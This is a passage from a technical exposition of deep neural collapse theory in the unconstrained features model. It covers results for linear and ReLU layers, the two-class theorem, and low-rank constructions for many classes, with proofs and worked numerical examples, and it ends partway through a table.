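The theorems about deep neural collapse rest on a simplification that *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (Mixon, Parshall and Pi, 2020) introduced for the last layer. The paper dropped everything below the final weight matrix and let the optimiser choose the last-layer features directly, as one free vector per training example. The usual justification, which Zhu and colleagues also give, is that modern networks have enough weights to produce almost any features on their training set.

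Mixon and colleagues used squared error without any penalty, which leaves infinitely many perfect solutions. If a weight matrix $W$ and a feature matrix $H$ reproduce the labels, so do $WA^{-1}$ and $AH$ for every invertible matrix $A$, and most of these pairs have no symmetry. Whether collapse occurs therefore depends on the starting point. In a simulation with three classes, gradient descent ended closer to a simplex ETF when it started closer to zero. An approximation for small weights and features gives a possible explanation. The part of the starting values that already has the collapsed form (identical features within each class, weight rows along the class means, and means that sum to zero) grows exponentially, while the rest stays bounded. Tirer and Bruna note that random starting values typically lead to solutions without collapse. If the squared weights and features are penalised,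 every global minimum is collapsed under the one-layer theorems from the first section.

### The deep model and what it leaves out

The deep unconstrained features model (DUFM) of Súkeník and colleagues keeps the last $L$ weight matrices instead of one. Let $H_1$ be the matrix whose columns are the $Kn$ free feature vectors, let $Y$ hold the matching one-hot labels, and let $\|A\|_F^2$ be the sum of the squared entries of $A$. The model minimises

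$$\frac12\left[\frac{1}{Kn}\big\|W_L\,\sigma(W_{L-1}\cdots\sigma(W_1H_1))-Y\big\|_F^2+\Big(\lambda_{W_1}\|W_1\|_F^2+\cdots+\lambda_{W_L}\|W_L\|_F^2\Big)+\lambda_{H_1}\|H_1\|_F^2\right].$$

The first term measures the error between the labels and the scores, which come from passing each free vector through the $L$ matrices, with ReLU between them and no biases. The terms in round brackets are weight decay, with a separate strength for each layer. The last term penalises large features. Without it, the optimiser could make the weights arbitrarily small and compensate by making the features large. Real training usually has no such term, and weight decay on the backbone is only a rough substitute.

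This formula does not include the images, so the model has no information about which classes look alike, and swapping the names of two classes turns one optimum into another. Mixon and colleagues point out that the model cannot predict anything about new images, because features exist only for the training examples. The model also leaves out the backbone's architecture, which in practice makes some features easier to learn than others.

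Súkeník and colleagues tested whether a real backbone can produce the features that the DUFM predicts. They optimised a DUFM with three weight matrices and two classes until it collapsed. They then replaced its free features with the output of an untrained 20-layer ResNet, froze the three matrices, and trained the ResNet on two CIFAR-10 classes. Collapse disappeared at the swap and returned during training. A backbone can therefore learn suitable features for its training images when the head is already fixed at a collapsed solution. The experiment does not show that a backbone and head trained together would reach the same solution.

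A theorem about the global minimum also does not establish whether training finds it. With one weight matrix, gradient descent can find it easily because every local minimum is global. Zhu and colleagues proved this for penalised cross-entropy, and Tirer and Bruna describe the same for squared error. With two or more weight matrices, the all-zero solution is a local minimum even when a much better solution exists. Near zero, a product of three or more small matrices is far smaller than their squares, so a small step away from zero increases the penalties more than it improves the fit. Training can therefore get stuck at zero, and the starting values need to be chosen with some care.

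### What a product of matrices costs

In a network without ReLU, the fit depends only on the product of all the matrices, while the penalties apply to each matrix separately. The first step in proving the theorems is therefore to find the matrices with the smallest total penalty that multiply to a given product.

For two positive numbers with $ab=s$, the quantity $\tfrac12(a^2+b^2)$ is at least $s$, and it equals $s$ when $a=b=\sqrt s$. The same holds for matrices, one singular value at a time. Tirer and Bruna use a lemma from Zhu and colleagues, which says that for a matrix $Z$ with singular values $s_1,s_2,\dots$

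$$\min_{AB=Z}\ \tfrac12\big(\|A\|_F^2+\|B\|_F^2\big)=\sum_k s_k=\|Z\|_* .$$

The sum of the singular values is the nuclear norm, written $\|Z\|_*$. If the two penalties have strengths $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, the minimum is $\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}\,\|Z\|_*$.

With $m$ factors, the cheapest choice gives each factor an equal share $s_k^{1/m}$ of every singular value, and the cost becomes

$$\min_{A_1\cdots A_m=Z}\ \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^m\|A_i\|_F^2=\frac m2\sum_k s_k^{2/m},$$

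as long as the matrices in between are wide enough for the rank of $Z$. Up to a constant and a power, this is a Schatten quasi-norm, $\big(\sum_k s_k^p\big)^{1/p}$ with $p=2/m$. The word "quasi" is there because for $p<1$ the triangle inequality fails.

The exponent $2/m$ determines whether a lower-rank matrix has a smaller weight-decay penalty. For example, the $2\times2$ identity matrix has singular values 1 and 1, and the $2\times2$ matrix of ones has singular values 2 and 0. With two factors, the penalty is 2 for both. With four factors, it is 4 for the identity and about 2.83 for the matrix of ones, and with ten factors it is 10 and about 5.74. As the number of factors $m$ grows, $\sum_k s_k^{2/m}$ approaches the number of non-zero singular values, which is the rank, so weight decay in a deep network comes close to penalizing rank. This is one source of low-rank bias, the tendency of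 deep networks to learn matrices with few non-zero singular values.

### Linear layers

Without ReLU, an orthogonal frame is optimal at any depth, even though it has the highest rank that $K$ class means can have and a penalty on rank seems to work against it. Tirer and Bruna proved this for two weight matrices, and Dang, Tran and colleagues (2023) proved it for any number in *Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*. Both proofs use squared error and no biases.

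The proof starts with DNC1, which is the easy part. In a linear network, the squared error is convex in the features, so if the features of a class differ, replacing each with the class mean cannot increase the error. It also reduces the penalty on the features. The features of each class therefore coincide at every optimum, and the problem reduces to one example per class, with $n\lambda_{H_1}$ in place of $\lambda_{H_1}$.

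With $n=1$, the label matrix is the identity $I_K$. Write $Z=W_L\cdots W_1H_1$ for the matrix of scores, with singular values $s_1,\dots,s_K$. It is a product of $L+1$ matrices, so the penalties add up to at least $\tfrac{L+1}{2}\bar\lambda\sum_k s_k^{2/(L+1)}$, where $\bar\lambda$ is the geometric mean of the $L+1$ penalty strengths. The fit depends on

$$\|Z-I_K\|_F^2=\sum_k s_k^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(Z)+K .$$

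The trace of $Z$ is at most $\sum_k s_k$, and it reaches that value only when $Z$ is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. Choosing such a $Z$ turns the squared distance into $\sum_k(s_k-1)^2$, and the whole objective becomes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\frac{(s_k-1)^2}{2K}+\frac{L+1}{2}\,\bar\lambda\,s_k^{2/(L+1)}\right].$$

This is a sum of $K$ identical problems, one for each singular value. For $L\ge2$, setting the derivative of a bracket to zero gives $(1-s)\,s^{(L-1)/(L+1)}=K\bar\lambda$. This equation has at most two positive solutions, and only the larger, $s^*$, can be a minimum. If the penalties are weak enough, $s^*$ gives a lower value than $s=0$, so all $K$ singular values equal $s^*$ and $Z=s^*I_K$.

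The class means follow from a balance between neighbouring matrices. At any minimum,

$$\lambda_{W_{l+1}}W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}=\lambda_{W_l}W_lW_l^\top,$$

and the same relation links $W_1$ to $H_1$. Otherwise the optimiser could shift size from one matrix to the next and reduce the penalty without changing the product. Substituting these relations into $Z^\top Z$ one after another turns it into a multiple of $(H_1^\top H_1)^{L+1}$. Since $Z^\top Z$ is a multiple of the identity, so is $H_1^\top H_1$. For the class means $M_l$ at layer $l$, the same substitutions make $M_l^\top M_l$ a multiple of $(H_1^\top H_1)^l$. DNC2 therefore holds at every layer.

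DNC3 holds only in a weaker form. Each row of the last weight matrix aligns with a class mean, and each row of the product $W_L\cdots W_l$ aligns with a class mean at layer $l$. The rows of a single hidden matrix $W_l$ lie in the span of the class means, but each can combine several means.

**The strength of the penalties.** Dang and colleagues give the exact condition for a non-zero solution. In the notation used here, for $L\ge2$ and $n$ examples per class, it is

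$$K^{L+1}\,n\,\lambda_{H_1}\lambda_{W_1}\cdots\lambda_{W_L}<\frac{(L-1)^{L-1}}{L^{2L}} .$$

Above this threshold, the best weights and features are all zero. One of Tirer and Bruna's simulations uses two weight matrices, four classes and 50 examples per class, with every penalty set to 0.005. The left side is then 0.0004 and the right side is 0.0625, and the equation for $s$ gives a correct-class score of about 0.92. As the penalties grow, the score falls to $(L-1)/L$ at the threshold and then jumps to zero, whereas with one weight matrix it shrinks smoothly to zero.

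**Rank.** The rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of any of its factors. A linear network that outputs the identity must therefore have rank $K$ in every matrix and at every layer, whatever the penalties are. An approximate fit with error below 1 also requires rank $K$, since every matrix of lower rank is at distance at least 1 from $I_K$. Low-rank bias can reduce a linear layer's rank below $K$ only by removing singular values of the scores, and each removal worsens the fit. Because the problem is the same for all $K$ singular values, removing one is worthwhile only when removing all of them is. ReLU can raise the rank, so the earlier layers of a nonlinear network can have lower rank than its output.

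Dang and colleagues also solved the case where some layer's width $R$ is smaller than $K$. The scores are then a multiple of a best rank-$R$ approximation of the identity, of which there are infinitely many. With three classes and a layer of width two, one global optimum places the class means 120 degrees apart, in a simplex ETF. Another makes two means perpendicular and puts the third at the origin, where the network cannot recognise that class.

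**Biases and class sizes.** Adding an unpenalised bias to the last layer changes the optimal frame from orthogonal to a simplex ETF, just as it does with one weight matrix. With unequal class sizes and no bias, the optimal class means remain perpendicular but differ in length, so DNC2 holds only in part. With one weight matrix, larger classes get longer weight rows and shorter class means. A class with fewer than $N^2\lambda_W\lambda_H$ examples, where $N$ is the total number of examples, gets a zero mean and a zero weight row. With 1,000 examples and both penalties at 0.01, the threshold is 100 examples.

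Dang and colleagues tested the predictions on CIFAR-10 by placing one, three, six or nine linear layers after a six-layer ReLU perceptron. They penalised the perceptron's output, as in the model. Without biases, the distances from collapse and from an orthogonal frame fell to small values at all four depths. This is more direct evidence that class means become orthogonal than the centred measurements in ordinary classifiers, but it comes from linear heads trained with the penalty used in the model. Dang and colleagues also tested a ResNet and a VGG network with ordinary weight decay on all the weights. Their most detailed ResNet results are for a last layer with a bias, where the predicted structure is a simplex ETF.

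Papyan and others found that the spread within classes shrinks from layer to layer in trained networks, which the linear model does not capture. A linear layer changes the within-class and between-class spread together, so Tirer and Bruna expected the pseudo-inverse measure of DNC1 to be nearly the same before and after it. In their simulations, both levels of features collapsed at a similar rate. They added ReLU to break this similarity.

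### ReLU between two layers

Tirer and Bruna's nonlinear model is the DUFM with $L=2$, so the scores are $W_2\,\sigma(W_1H_1)$. They proved that at a global minimum the features after ReLU collapse to an orthogonal frame and the rows of $W_2$ align with it, provided that

$$\|W_1H_1\|_*=\|\sigma(W_1H_1)\|_* .$$

The theorem requires layers wider than $K$ and covers only the features after ReLU. Before ReLU, the class means need not be orthogonal, as the three-class example from the first section shows. The matrix of its centred means has $\tfrac23$ on the diagonal, $-\tfrac13$ everywhere else, and singular values 1, 1 and 0. ReLU turns it into $\tfrac23I_3$, with three singular values of $\tfrac23$. Both matrices have nuclear norm 2, so weight decay penalizes the simplex ETF and the orthogonal frame that ReLU produces from it equally. Because $W_1$ and $H_1$ are balanced, the free features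 then have the shape of a simplex ETF too.

In simulations, adding ReLU made the two levels of features differ in shape and in how fast they collapsed. Tirer and Bruna found similar curves for an 18-layer ResNet trained on MNIST with squared error, weight decay and no bias in the last layer. However, they compared the ResNet's centred class means with a simplex ETF, which does not test whether the class means are orthogonal.

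We can see from the proof why the theorem needs its assumption about the nuclear norm. Let $A=W_1H_1$ be the features before ReLU. By the two-factor formula, the smallest regularization penalty over all $W_1$ and $H_1$ with product $A$ is $\sqrt{\lambda_{W_1}\lambda_{H_1}}\,\|A\|_*$. The ReLU problem is therefore to choose $W_2$ and $A$ so that $W_2\,\sigma(A)$ fits the labels, with a penalty on $A$ proportional to $\|A\|_*$. The linear problem is the same with $A$ in place of $\sigma(A)$, and its optima are orthogonal frames.

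One of those frames lies along the coordinate axes. It has no negative entries, so ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the minimum of the ReLU problem is no higher than that of the linear problem. Conversely, if $A$ is optimal for the ReLU problem, we can use $\sigma(A)$ as the features in the linear problem. The fit and the penalty on $W_2$ stay the same, and only the nuclear norm term changes, from $\|A\|_*$ to $\|\sigma(A)\|_*$. If this term does not increase, the linear minimum is no higher than the ReLU minimum. The two minima are then equal, so $\sigma(A)$ is optimal for the linear problem and must be an orthogonal frame.

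If the price does rise, the argument breaks down. Negative entries in $A$ would then give the network the features $\sigma(A)$ for less than they cost in a linear network, and some other arrangement might beat every orthogonal frame. Replacing negative entries with zeros might seem bound to make a matrix cheaper, but Súkeník and colleagues point out that $\|\sigma(A)\|_*\le\|A\|_*$ fails for general matrices. A three-by-three example is enough:

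$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \sigma(A)=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values of $A$ are $\sqrt3$, $\sqrt3$ and 0, which sum to about 3.46. Those of $\sigma(A)$ are about 1.80, 1.25 and 0.45, which sum to about 3.49. Setting the single negative entry to zero raises both the rank and the nuclear norm.

This matrix does not contradict the theorem, because it is not a solution of the ReLU problem. It means that a proof cannot rely on the inequality holding for all matrices, but the inequality may still hold at every optimum. Tirer and Bruna found equality in all their simulations and conjectured that equality always holds at a global minimum. Súkeník and colleagues later removed the need for the assumption in the case of two classes.

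## Two classes at any depth

With two classes, an orthogonal frame is optimal however many ReLU layers the model has. Súkeník and colleagues proved this in 2023 for squared error with weight decay, without the nuclear norm assumption that Tirer and Bruna needed. They also found in experiments that gradient descent on the model reached the optimum as long as the layers were wide enough. The evidence from networks trained on real images is weaker.

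### The theorem

Write $H_l$ for the features at layer $l$ just before ReLU, so that $H_2=W_1H_1$ and $H_{l+1}=W_l\,\sigma(H_l)$ for $l\ge2$. The free features $H_1$ enter $W_1$ directly, with no ReLU in between. Take $K=2$ and $L\ge2$, with at least two units in every layer, and suppose that

$$n\,\lambda_{H_1}\lambda_{W_1}\cdots\lambda_{W_L}<\frac{(L-1)^{L-1}}{2^{L+1}L^{2L}} .$$

Then every global minimum of the deep unconstrained features model has the following properties:

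- DNC1 holds at every layer, before and after ReLU.
- DNC2 holds after ReLU for $\sigma(H_2),\dots,\sigma(H_L)$, and before ReLU for $H_3,\dots,H_L$.
- DNC3 holds for $W_2,\dots,W_L$.

If the left side is larger than the right, the only optimum has all weights and features equal to zero. If the two sides are equal, the optima include the collapsed solutions, the zero solution, and some solutions without DNC.

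The condition is mild. With one example per class and all penalties equally strong, the limit on their strength is about 0.198 for $L=2$, 0.136 for $L=3$ and 0.046 for $L=10$. With $n$ examples per class, the limit shrinks by a factor of $n^{1/(L+1)}$. For $L=3$ and 5,000 examples per class, it is about 0.016, roughly thirty times the weight decay that Rangamani and colleagues typically used.

For $K=2$, this is exactly the threshold that Dang and colleagues found for linear layers. The lowest achievable loss is also the same, but the weights differ. In a linear network, we can rotate the features of a hidden layer and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing the loss, so a row of a hidden matrix can combine several class means. ReLU does not allow such rotations, and each row has to align with a single class mean.

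### Solving for one matrix at a time

The proof starts with one example per class, so each feature matrix has two columns. It works backwards from the last weight matrix. At each step, it holds the singular values of the features fixed and finds the weights that minimize the objective. The minimum depends only on those singular values.

**The last matrix.** Let $s_{L,1}$ and $s_{L,2}$ be the singular values of $\sigma(H_L)$. Choosing $W_L$ is then ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on the squared weights, which has a known solution. The fit and the penalty on $W_L$ together cost

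$$\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{2}\frac{\lambda_{W_L}}{s_{L,k}^2+2\lambda_{W_L}} .$$

Larger features make this cost smaller, but the earlier matrices have to produce them.

Suppose the features entering a hidden matrix $W$ are the columns $x$ and $y$ of a matrix $X$, and the features after the next ReLU should be the columns $a$ and $b$ of a matrix $A$. Wherever $A$ has a zero, $W$ can produce any number that is zero or negative, because ReLU turns it into zero. This leaves more choices for $W$, which might seem to allow smaller weights.

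The extra freedom does not help here. Suppose a row $w$ must give a positive number for class 1 and zero after ReLU for class 2. The shortest $w$ with the right value of $w\cdot x$ is a multiple of $x$. Both $x$ and $y$ come out of an earlier ReLU and have no negative entries, so this $w$ gives $w\cdot y\ge0$. If $w\cdot y$ is positive, $w$ has to change, and the shortest $w$ that meets both requirements has $w\cdot y=0$. The best $W$ therefore never produces negative numbers, and ReLU leaves its output unchanged. This step depends on $X$ having no negative entries, which Súkeník and colleagues added as a condition of the lemma in the conference version of their paper.

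The cheapest $W$ for a given $A$ has squared size

$$\|W\|_F^2=\frac{\|a\|^2\|y\|^2-2(a\cdot b)(x\cdot y)+\|b\|^2\|x\|^2}{\|x\|^2\|y\|^2-(x\cdot y)^2} .$$

Now let $A$ vary while its singular values $s_1\ge s_2$ stay fixed. If $X$ has singular values $\tilde s_1\ge\tilde s_2>0$, the minimum is

$$\left(s_1/\tilde s_1\right)^2+\left(s_2/\tilde s_2\right)^2 .$$

The $W$ with the smallest squared Frobenius norm maps the stronger input direction to the stronger output direction and the weaker to the weaker. Its squared norm is the sum of the squares of the two stretching factors. (The lemma as printed omits the squares, but its proof ends with them and the rest of the argument depends on them.) For example, the class means $(4,1)$ and $(1,4)$ from the first section have singular values 5 and 3. Turning them into perpendicular vectors of length 4 requires a squared norm of $16/25+16/9$, about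 2.42. If the means were already perpendicular with length 4, keeping them that way would require only 2.

By the two-factor formula from the previous section, the smallest regularization penalty for a first matrix $W_1$ and free features $H_1$ with product $H_2$ is $\sqrt{\lambda_{W_1}\lambda_{H_1}}\,\|H_2\|_*$. This is the only step where negative entries could lower the penalty, because $H_1$ can have entries of either sign. Tirer and Bruna had to assume that they do not lower it.

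With two columns, $\|H_2\|_*$ cannot be smaller than $\|\sigma(H_2)\|_*$. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the singular values of $\sigma(H_2)$, and let $\delta$ be the sum of the squares of the negative entries of $H_2$. These entries raise the sum of the squared singular values from $s_1^2+s_2^2$ to $s_1^2+s_2^2+\delta$. If we place them as well as possible, they also lower the product of the singular values, from $s_1s_2$ to $s_1s_2-\delta/2$. The square of the nuclear norm is the sum of squares plus twice the product:

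$$(s_1^2+s_2^2+\delta)+2\left(s_1s_2-\frac{\delta}{2}\right)=(s_1+s_2)^2 .$$

The two changes cancel exactly. The minimum cost is therefore $\sqrt{\lambda_{W_1}\lambda_{H_1}}\,(s_1+s_2)$, with or without negative entries.

Súkeník and colleagues proved a more general version of this lemma that covers several linear matrices before the first ReLU. The quantity to minimize is then a Schatten quasi-norm with an exponent below 1, which favours unequal singular values. The minimizing $H$ always has rank one, even though $\sigma(H)$ can have rank two.

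### Two identical problems

Adding up these costs leaves an objective that contains only singular values. Write $x_l$ for the square of one singular value of $\sigma(H_l)$. The first singular values of all the layers contribute

$$\frac12\left[\frac{\lambda_{W_L}}{x_L+2\lambda_{W_L}}+\lambda_{W_2}\frac{x_3}{x_2}+\cdots+\lambda_{W_{L-1}}\frac{x_L}{x_{L-1}}\right]+\sqrt{\lambda_{W_1}\lambda_{H_1}x_2} ,$$

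and the second singular values contribute the same expression with their own values of $x_l$. The two parts share no variables, so we can minimise them separately.

When all the strengths equal $\lambda$, the minimum is easy to find. Everything after the first fraction is $\lambda/2$ times a sum of $L$ terms, namely the $L-2$ ratios and $\sqrt{x_2}$ counted twice. The product of these terms is $x_L$, whatever the values in between. A sum of positive terms with a fixed product is smallest when the terms are equal, so each of them is $x_L^{1/L}$. If we call this common value $q$, the cost becomes

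$$\frac{\lambda}{2(q^L+2\lambda)}+\frac{L\lambda}{2}\,q .$$

This curve first rises as $q$ grows from zero. It is concave up to a certain point and convex after it, so it has at most one local minimum with $q>0$. That minimum is lower than the value at $q=0$ exactly when the theorem's condition holds. Unequal strengths change the constants but not the shape.

Below the threshold, each part therefore has a single optimal solution, and the two solutions are the same because the parts are identical. The two singular values of $\sigma(H_l)$ are then equal at every layer from the second on, so its two columns are perpendicular and equally long, which is DNC2. At the threshold, $q=0$ and the positive $q$ are both optimal, so the two singular values can differ, which gives the additional optimal solutions without DNC.

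DNC2 before ReLU and DNC3 follow from the earlier steps. The outputs of the intermediate weight matrices have no negative entries, so $H_l=\sigma(H_l)$ for $l\ge3$. Two orthogonal vectors with no negative entries cannot both be positive in the same position, so each hidden unit responds to at most one class after ReLU. The weight row with the smallest norm that produces such a response is a multiple of that class's mean.

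### A worked case

Take $L=2$, one example per class and all penalties equal to 0.05. The cost for one singular value, with $x=x_2$, is

$$\frac{0.05}{2(x+0.1)}+0.05\sqrt x .$$

Its minimum value is about 0.072, at $x\approx0.864$, and its value at $x=0$ is 0.25. Keeping one singular value and dropping the other would therefore give a total of about 0.322, compared with 0.145 for keeping both.

One optimal network has two hidden units, with $W_1$, $W_2$ and $H_1$ each equal to 0.964 times the identity matrix. The features after ReLU are $(0.930,0)$ and $(0,0.930)$, and the correct class gets a score of about 0.896. The next table shows how this case changes as the penalties grow.

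| Strength of every penalty | Squared singular value | Correct-class score | Cost per singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.864 | 0.896 | 0.072 |
| 0.10 | 0.722 | 0.783 | 0.139 |
| 0.15 | 0.568 | 0.654 | 0.199 |
| 0.198 | 0.397 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.20 | 0.391 | 0.494 | 0.251 |

The threshold is $128^{-1/3}$, about 0.198. In the last row, a local minimum with positive features still exists, but its objective value is slightly above 0.25, so the zero network is optimal.

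### Why the free features are an exception

The theorem does not give DNC2 for $H_1$ or $H_2$, because negative entries are free in the first step. If $x$ and $y$ are the two columns of $\sigma(H_2)$, then $H_2$ can have the columns

$$x-ty\quad\text{and}\quad y-tx$$

for any $t$ between 0 and 1. Its singular values are $(1+t)\|x\|$ and $(1-t)\|x\|$, which always add up to $2\|x\|$. ReLU removes the negative part and leaves $x$ and $y$.

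The free features of the two classes then have cosine $-t$, so any angle from 90 to 180 degrees is optimal. With $t=\tfrac12$, the angle is 120 degrees for the free features and about 143 degrees after $W_1$. In the worked case with $t=1$, the free features have rank one and form a simplex ETF, with class 1 at $0.964$ and class 2 at $-0.964$ on a single axis. The first weight matrix copies the coordinate into one hidden unit and its negative into another, and ReLU then produces the same orthogonal frame as before, with the same total penalty.

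DNC3 also holds for $W_1$, although the theorem leaves that case open too. The two free class means, $h_1$ and $h_2$, have equal length and cosine $-t$. A hidden unit that belongs to class 1 must output a positive number $u$ for $h_1$ and $-tu$ for $h_2$. The shortest row of weights that produces these outputs is a multiple of $h_1$. So the rows of $W_1$ align with the free class means even when those means are far from perpendicular.

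### Why the features of a class coincide

In the linear model, the proof of DNC1 replaces every feature with its class mean, which cannot increase the loss. With ReLU, the scores are no longer linear in the features. Averaging could then make the fit worse, so Súkeník and colleagues argue by contradiction instead.

Suppose some optimal solution has two different feature vectors in the same class. With the weights fixed, each example adds its own fitting error and feature penalty to the objective. All examples of a class must add the same amount, because otherwise we could lower the objective by replacing a feature vector that adds more with one that adds less. So we can copy any one feature vector of the class to all the others and still have an optimum. Copying different vectors gives different collapsed optima with the same weights. Keeping one example per class turns each of these into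 an optimum of the problem with $n=1$, where $n\lambda_{H_1}$ replaces $\lambda_{H_1}$.

That problem does not allow two such optima, because the weights determine the free features:

1. By DNC3, the non-zero rows of $W_2$ point in exactly two directions, which must be those of the class means in $\sigma(H_2)$. The unique singular values fix their lengths, and the scores fix which direction belongs to which class.
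2. The singular values of $W_1$ are proportional to $\sqrt{1+t}$ and $\sqrt{1-t}$, so $W_1$ determines $t$, and with it $H_2$.
3. Among all features that $W_1$ maps to $H_2$, only the shortest are optimal, and they are unique.

The free features within each class must therefore be identical. Its features in every later layer are then identical too, and DNC2 and DNC3 carry over from the case $n=1$. The preprint skipped the first of the three steps, going straight from $\sigma(H_2)$ to $t$. Súkeník and colleagues added it in the conference version.

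### Gradient descent on the model

To test whether training finds this optimum, Súkeník and colleagues ran gradient descent from random starting values on models with $L=3$ and $L=6$. They used 64 units per layer, $n=50$ and penalties of 0.0005. The theorem's limit is about 100 times this value for $L=3$ and about 84 times for $L=6$. They ran each setting ten times, for 100,000 steps per run.

The final loss matched the theoretical optimum at both depths. The within-class spread fell towards zero in all layers, and faster in those closer to the output. The condition number of the class means approached 1 for all features the theorem covers. These measurements use the uncentred class means, so they test the orthogonal frame directly. In the deeper layers, the rows of the weight matrices were less than one degree from the nearest class mean, and the alignment was even closer in $W_1$.

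The class means of $H_1$ and $H_2$ did not become orthogonal. With $L=10$ they sometimes did. The loss is the same for every value of $t$, including $t=0$, so this difference must come from how gradient descent moves through the model, and Súkeník and colleagues do not explain it.

Width affected whether training reached the optimum much more than depth did. With $L=4$, no run reached it when the layers had two units, and few did with five. With ten units most runs succeeded, often after a long stay near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat but not minimal. With 20 units or more, all ten runs succeeded. The theorem also holds for a width of two, so DNC was optimal even in the networks where every run failed.

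Súkeník and colleagues also show one run, which they call cherry-picked, where a network with ten units per layer stayed at a nearly optimal loss for a long time. The distances from DNC fell sharply when the loss dropped to the optimum, so a loss close to the minimum is not enough for collapse. Stronger weight decay, within the range 0.0001 to 0.0017, made the networks collapse sooner but did not change their final state.

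### Real images under a collapsed head

For the frozen-head experiment in the previous section, Súkeník and colleagues trained the head with $n=5000$ and penalties of 0.00001. They then froze the collapsed head and trained a ResNet backbone under it for 10,000 passes through two classes of CIFAR-10. They added a fully connected layer to the backbone to give it an output with 64 entries. The result held for three separately trained heads with seven ResNets each, for a head with five weight matrices, and for two other convolutional backbones, VGG13 and DenseNet121. The reported results exclude a minority of runs that never exceeded 50% training accuracy, which is chance level for two classes.

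Much of the collapse in this experiment follows from the frozen weights. In a fully collapsed head, every row of $W_1$ lies along one of two directions, so the first layer reduces any feature vector from the backbone to two numbers, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. If the resulting numbers are $p$ and $r$, the features after ReLU are $px+ry$, up to a constant, where $x$ and $y$ are the class means from the head's own training. Each later matrix has rows along the two class means of its layer, so it scales $p$ and $r$ by the same factor. The final scores are therefore $p$ and $r$, up to scale.

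An image's scores therefore determine its features in every hidden layer after $W_1$. If the backbone gets the scores of all training images close to their one-hot targets, those layers must show DNC1, DNC2 and DNC3, whatever backbone produced the features. Only the backbone's output can vary within a class, in directions that $W_1$ maps to zero.

The measured collapse therefore adds little to the fact that the backbones could fit 10,000 photographs through this head.

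The theorem by Min and colleagues covers two-layer ReLU networks whose weights all train together on real inputs. It assumes that inputs of different classes have negative inner products and, for two classes, uses the logistic or exponential loss. The weights start very small, and each hidden unit's output weight keeps its initial sign. While the weights are still small, units with positive output weights turn towards the inputs of one class and units with negative output weights turn towards those of the other, until the features of the two classes are orthogonal. The features within each class line up later, as the weights grow. The result has the same structure as the optimum of the DUFM, with every active unit responding to one class, except that the class means need not have equal length.

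### Where the proof needs two classes

Two steps of the proof rely on the feature matrices having only two columns. The first is the formula for the matrices in the middle, which Súkeník and colleagues thought would probably extend to more classes with a new proof. The second is the claim that ReLU cannot increase the nuclear norm, which fails for the three-by-three matrix in the previous section.

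Low-rank bias can also do very little with two classes, because the class means need rank two, the rank of the orthogonal frame, in every hidden layer after the first ReLU. These means have no negative entries. If they had rank one, they would be non-negative multiples of a single vector, and every later matrix and ReLU would preserve this. The scores would then also have rank one and could not fit both labels. With three or more classes, the means can lie in a plane without being multiples of one another, and a later ReLU can raise their rank.

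In 2023, Súkeník and colleagues expected the theorem to hold for more than two classes. The inequality holds whenever the features after ReLU form an orthogonal frame, and they had trouble finding counterexamples close to such a frame. They believed that giving up orthogonality would raise the other terms of the loss by more than it could lower the nuclear norm. A year later, Súkeník and colleagues constructed lower-rank solutions that achieve a lower loss than any orthogonal frame when there are enough classes and layers.

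## Many classes trained with squared error

The orthogonal frame is not optimal when the ReLU model has enough classes and layers. Súkeník and colleagues proved this in 2024 by constructing a different arrangement of the class means that has lower loss than every orthogonal frame when $K\ge6$ and $L\ge4$, or when $K\ge10$ and $L=3$. The proof requires at least $K$ units in every layer and penalties weak enough that the best network is not zero. The features of each class still coincide in this arrangement, so DNC1 holds. DNC2 fails because the class means in the middle layers span only about $\sqrt{2K}$ dimensions, too few for $K$ perpendicular vectors.

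### Why weight decay favours low rank

Suppose first that the model has a single ReLU, just before the last matrix $W_L$. The class means that enter this ReLU are $A=W_{L-1}\cdots W_1H_1$, a product of $L$ matrices. By the earlier formula for such products, the smallest penalty for producing $A$ is proportional to $\sum_k s_k^{2/L}$, where $s_k$ are the singular values of $A$. With many layers, this penalty is nearly proportional to the rank of $A$. In a linear network $A$ needs rank $K$, but here only $\sigma(A)$ does, and $A$ can have lower rank because ReLU can raise it.

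For example, six class means can lie at the two ends of three perpendicular axes, forming the corners of an octahedron. These six vectors have rank three. The layer can have one unit for each corner, which outputs 1 for its own class, $-1$ for the opposite class and 0 for the other four. ReLU then changes each $-1$ to 0, leaving six perpendicular vectors of length 1.

Before ReLU, the octahedron has three singular values of 2. An orthogonal frame that gives the same output has six singular values of 1. The sum in the penalty is therefore $3\cdot2^{2/L}$ for the octahedron and 6 for the frame. The two sums are equal for $L=2$, but the octahedron's falls to 4.24 for $L=4$ and 3.45 for $L=10$.

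In the full model, a ReLU follows every hidden matrix and would set the octahedron's negative entries to zero as early as the second layer. A low-rank arrangement passes through the middle layers unchanged only if none of its entries are negative. This condition rules out rank one for two classes, as the previous section explained, but still allows rank four for six classes.

*The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) calls this explanation by low-rank bias heuristic. The proof that the frame is not optimal compares the losses of two explicit solutions, so it doesn't depend on the explanation.

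### Six classes as lines between four points

The construction starts from a complete graph, which is a set of $r$ points with a line between every pair. Each of the $K=r(r-1)/2$ lines stands for one class. For example, four points give six classes, named 12, 13, 14, 23, 24 and 34 after the points that each line joins.

The middle layers have one hidden unit for each point, and each class activates the units of its two endpoints. Class 12 has the feature vector $(1,1,0,0)$ and class 34 has $(0,0,1,1)$. If a layer has more than four units, the extra ones can be zero, or the activations of the first four can be spread across all the units.

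The matrix $W_{L-1}$ then has six rows, each with two entries of $+\tfrac12$ and two of $-\tfrac12$. For example, the row $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ gives 1 for class 12, $-1$ for class 34 and 0 for the rest. The table shows all six classes as they pass through the network. Its last two columns list the six units in the order 12, 34, 13, 24, 14, 23.

| Class | Middle layers | Before the last ReLU | After the last ReLU |
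|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $(1,1,0,0)$ | $(1,-1,0,0,0,0)$ | $(1,0,0,0,0,0)$ |
| 34 | $(0,0,1,1)$ | $(-1,1,0,0,0,0)$ | $(0,1,0,0,0,0)$ |
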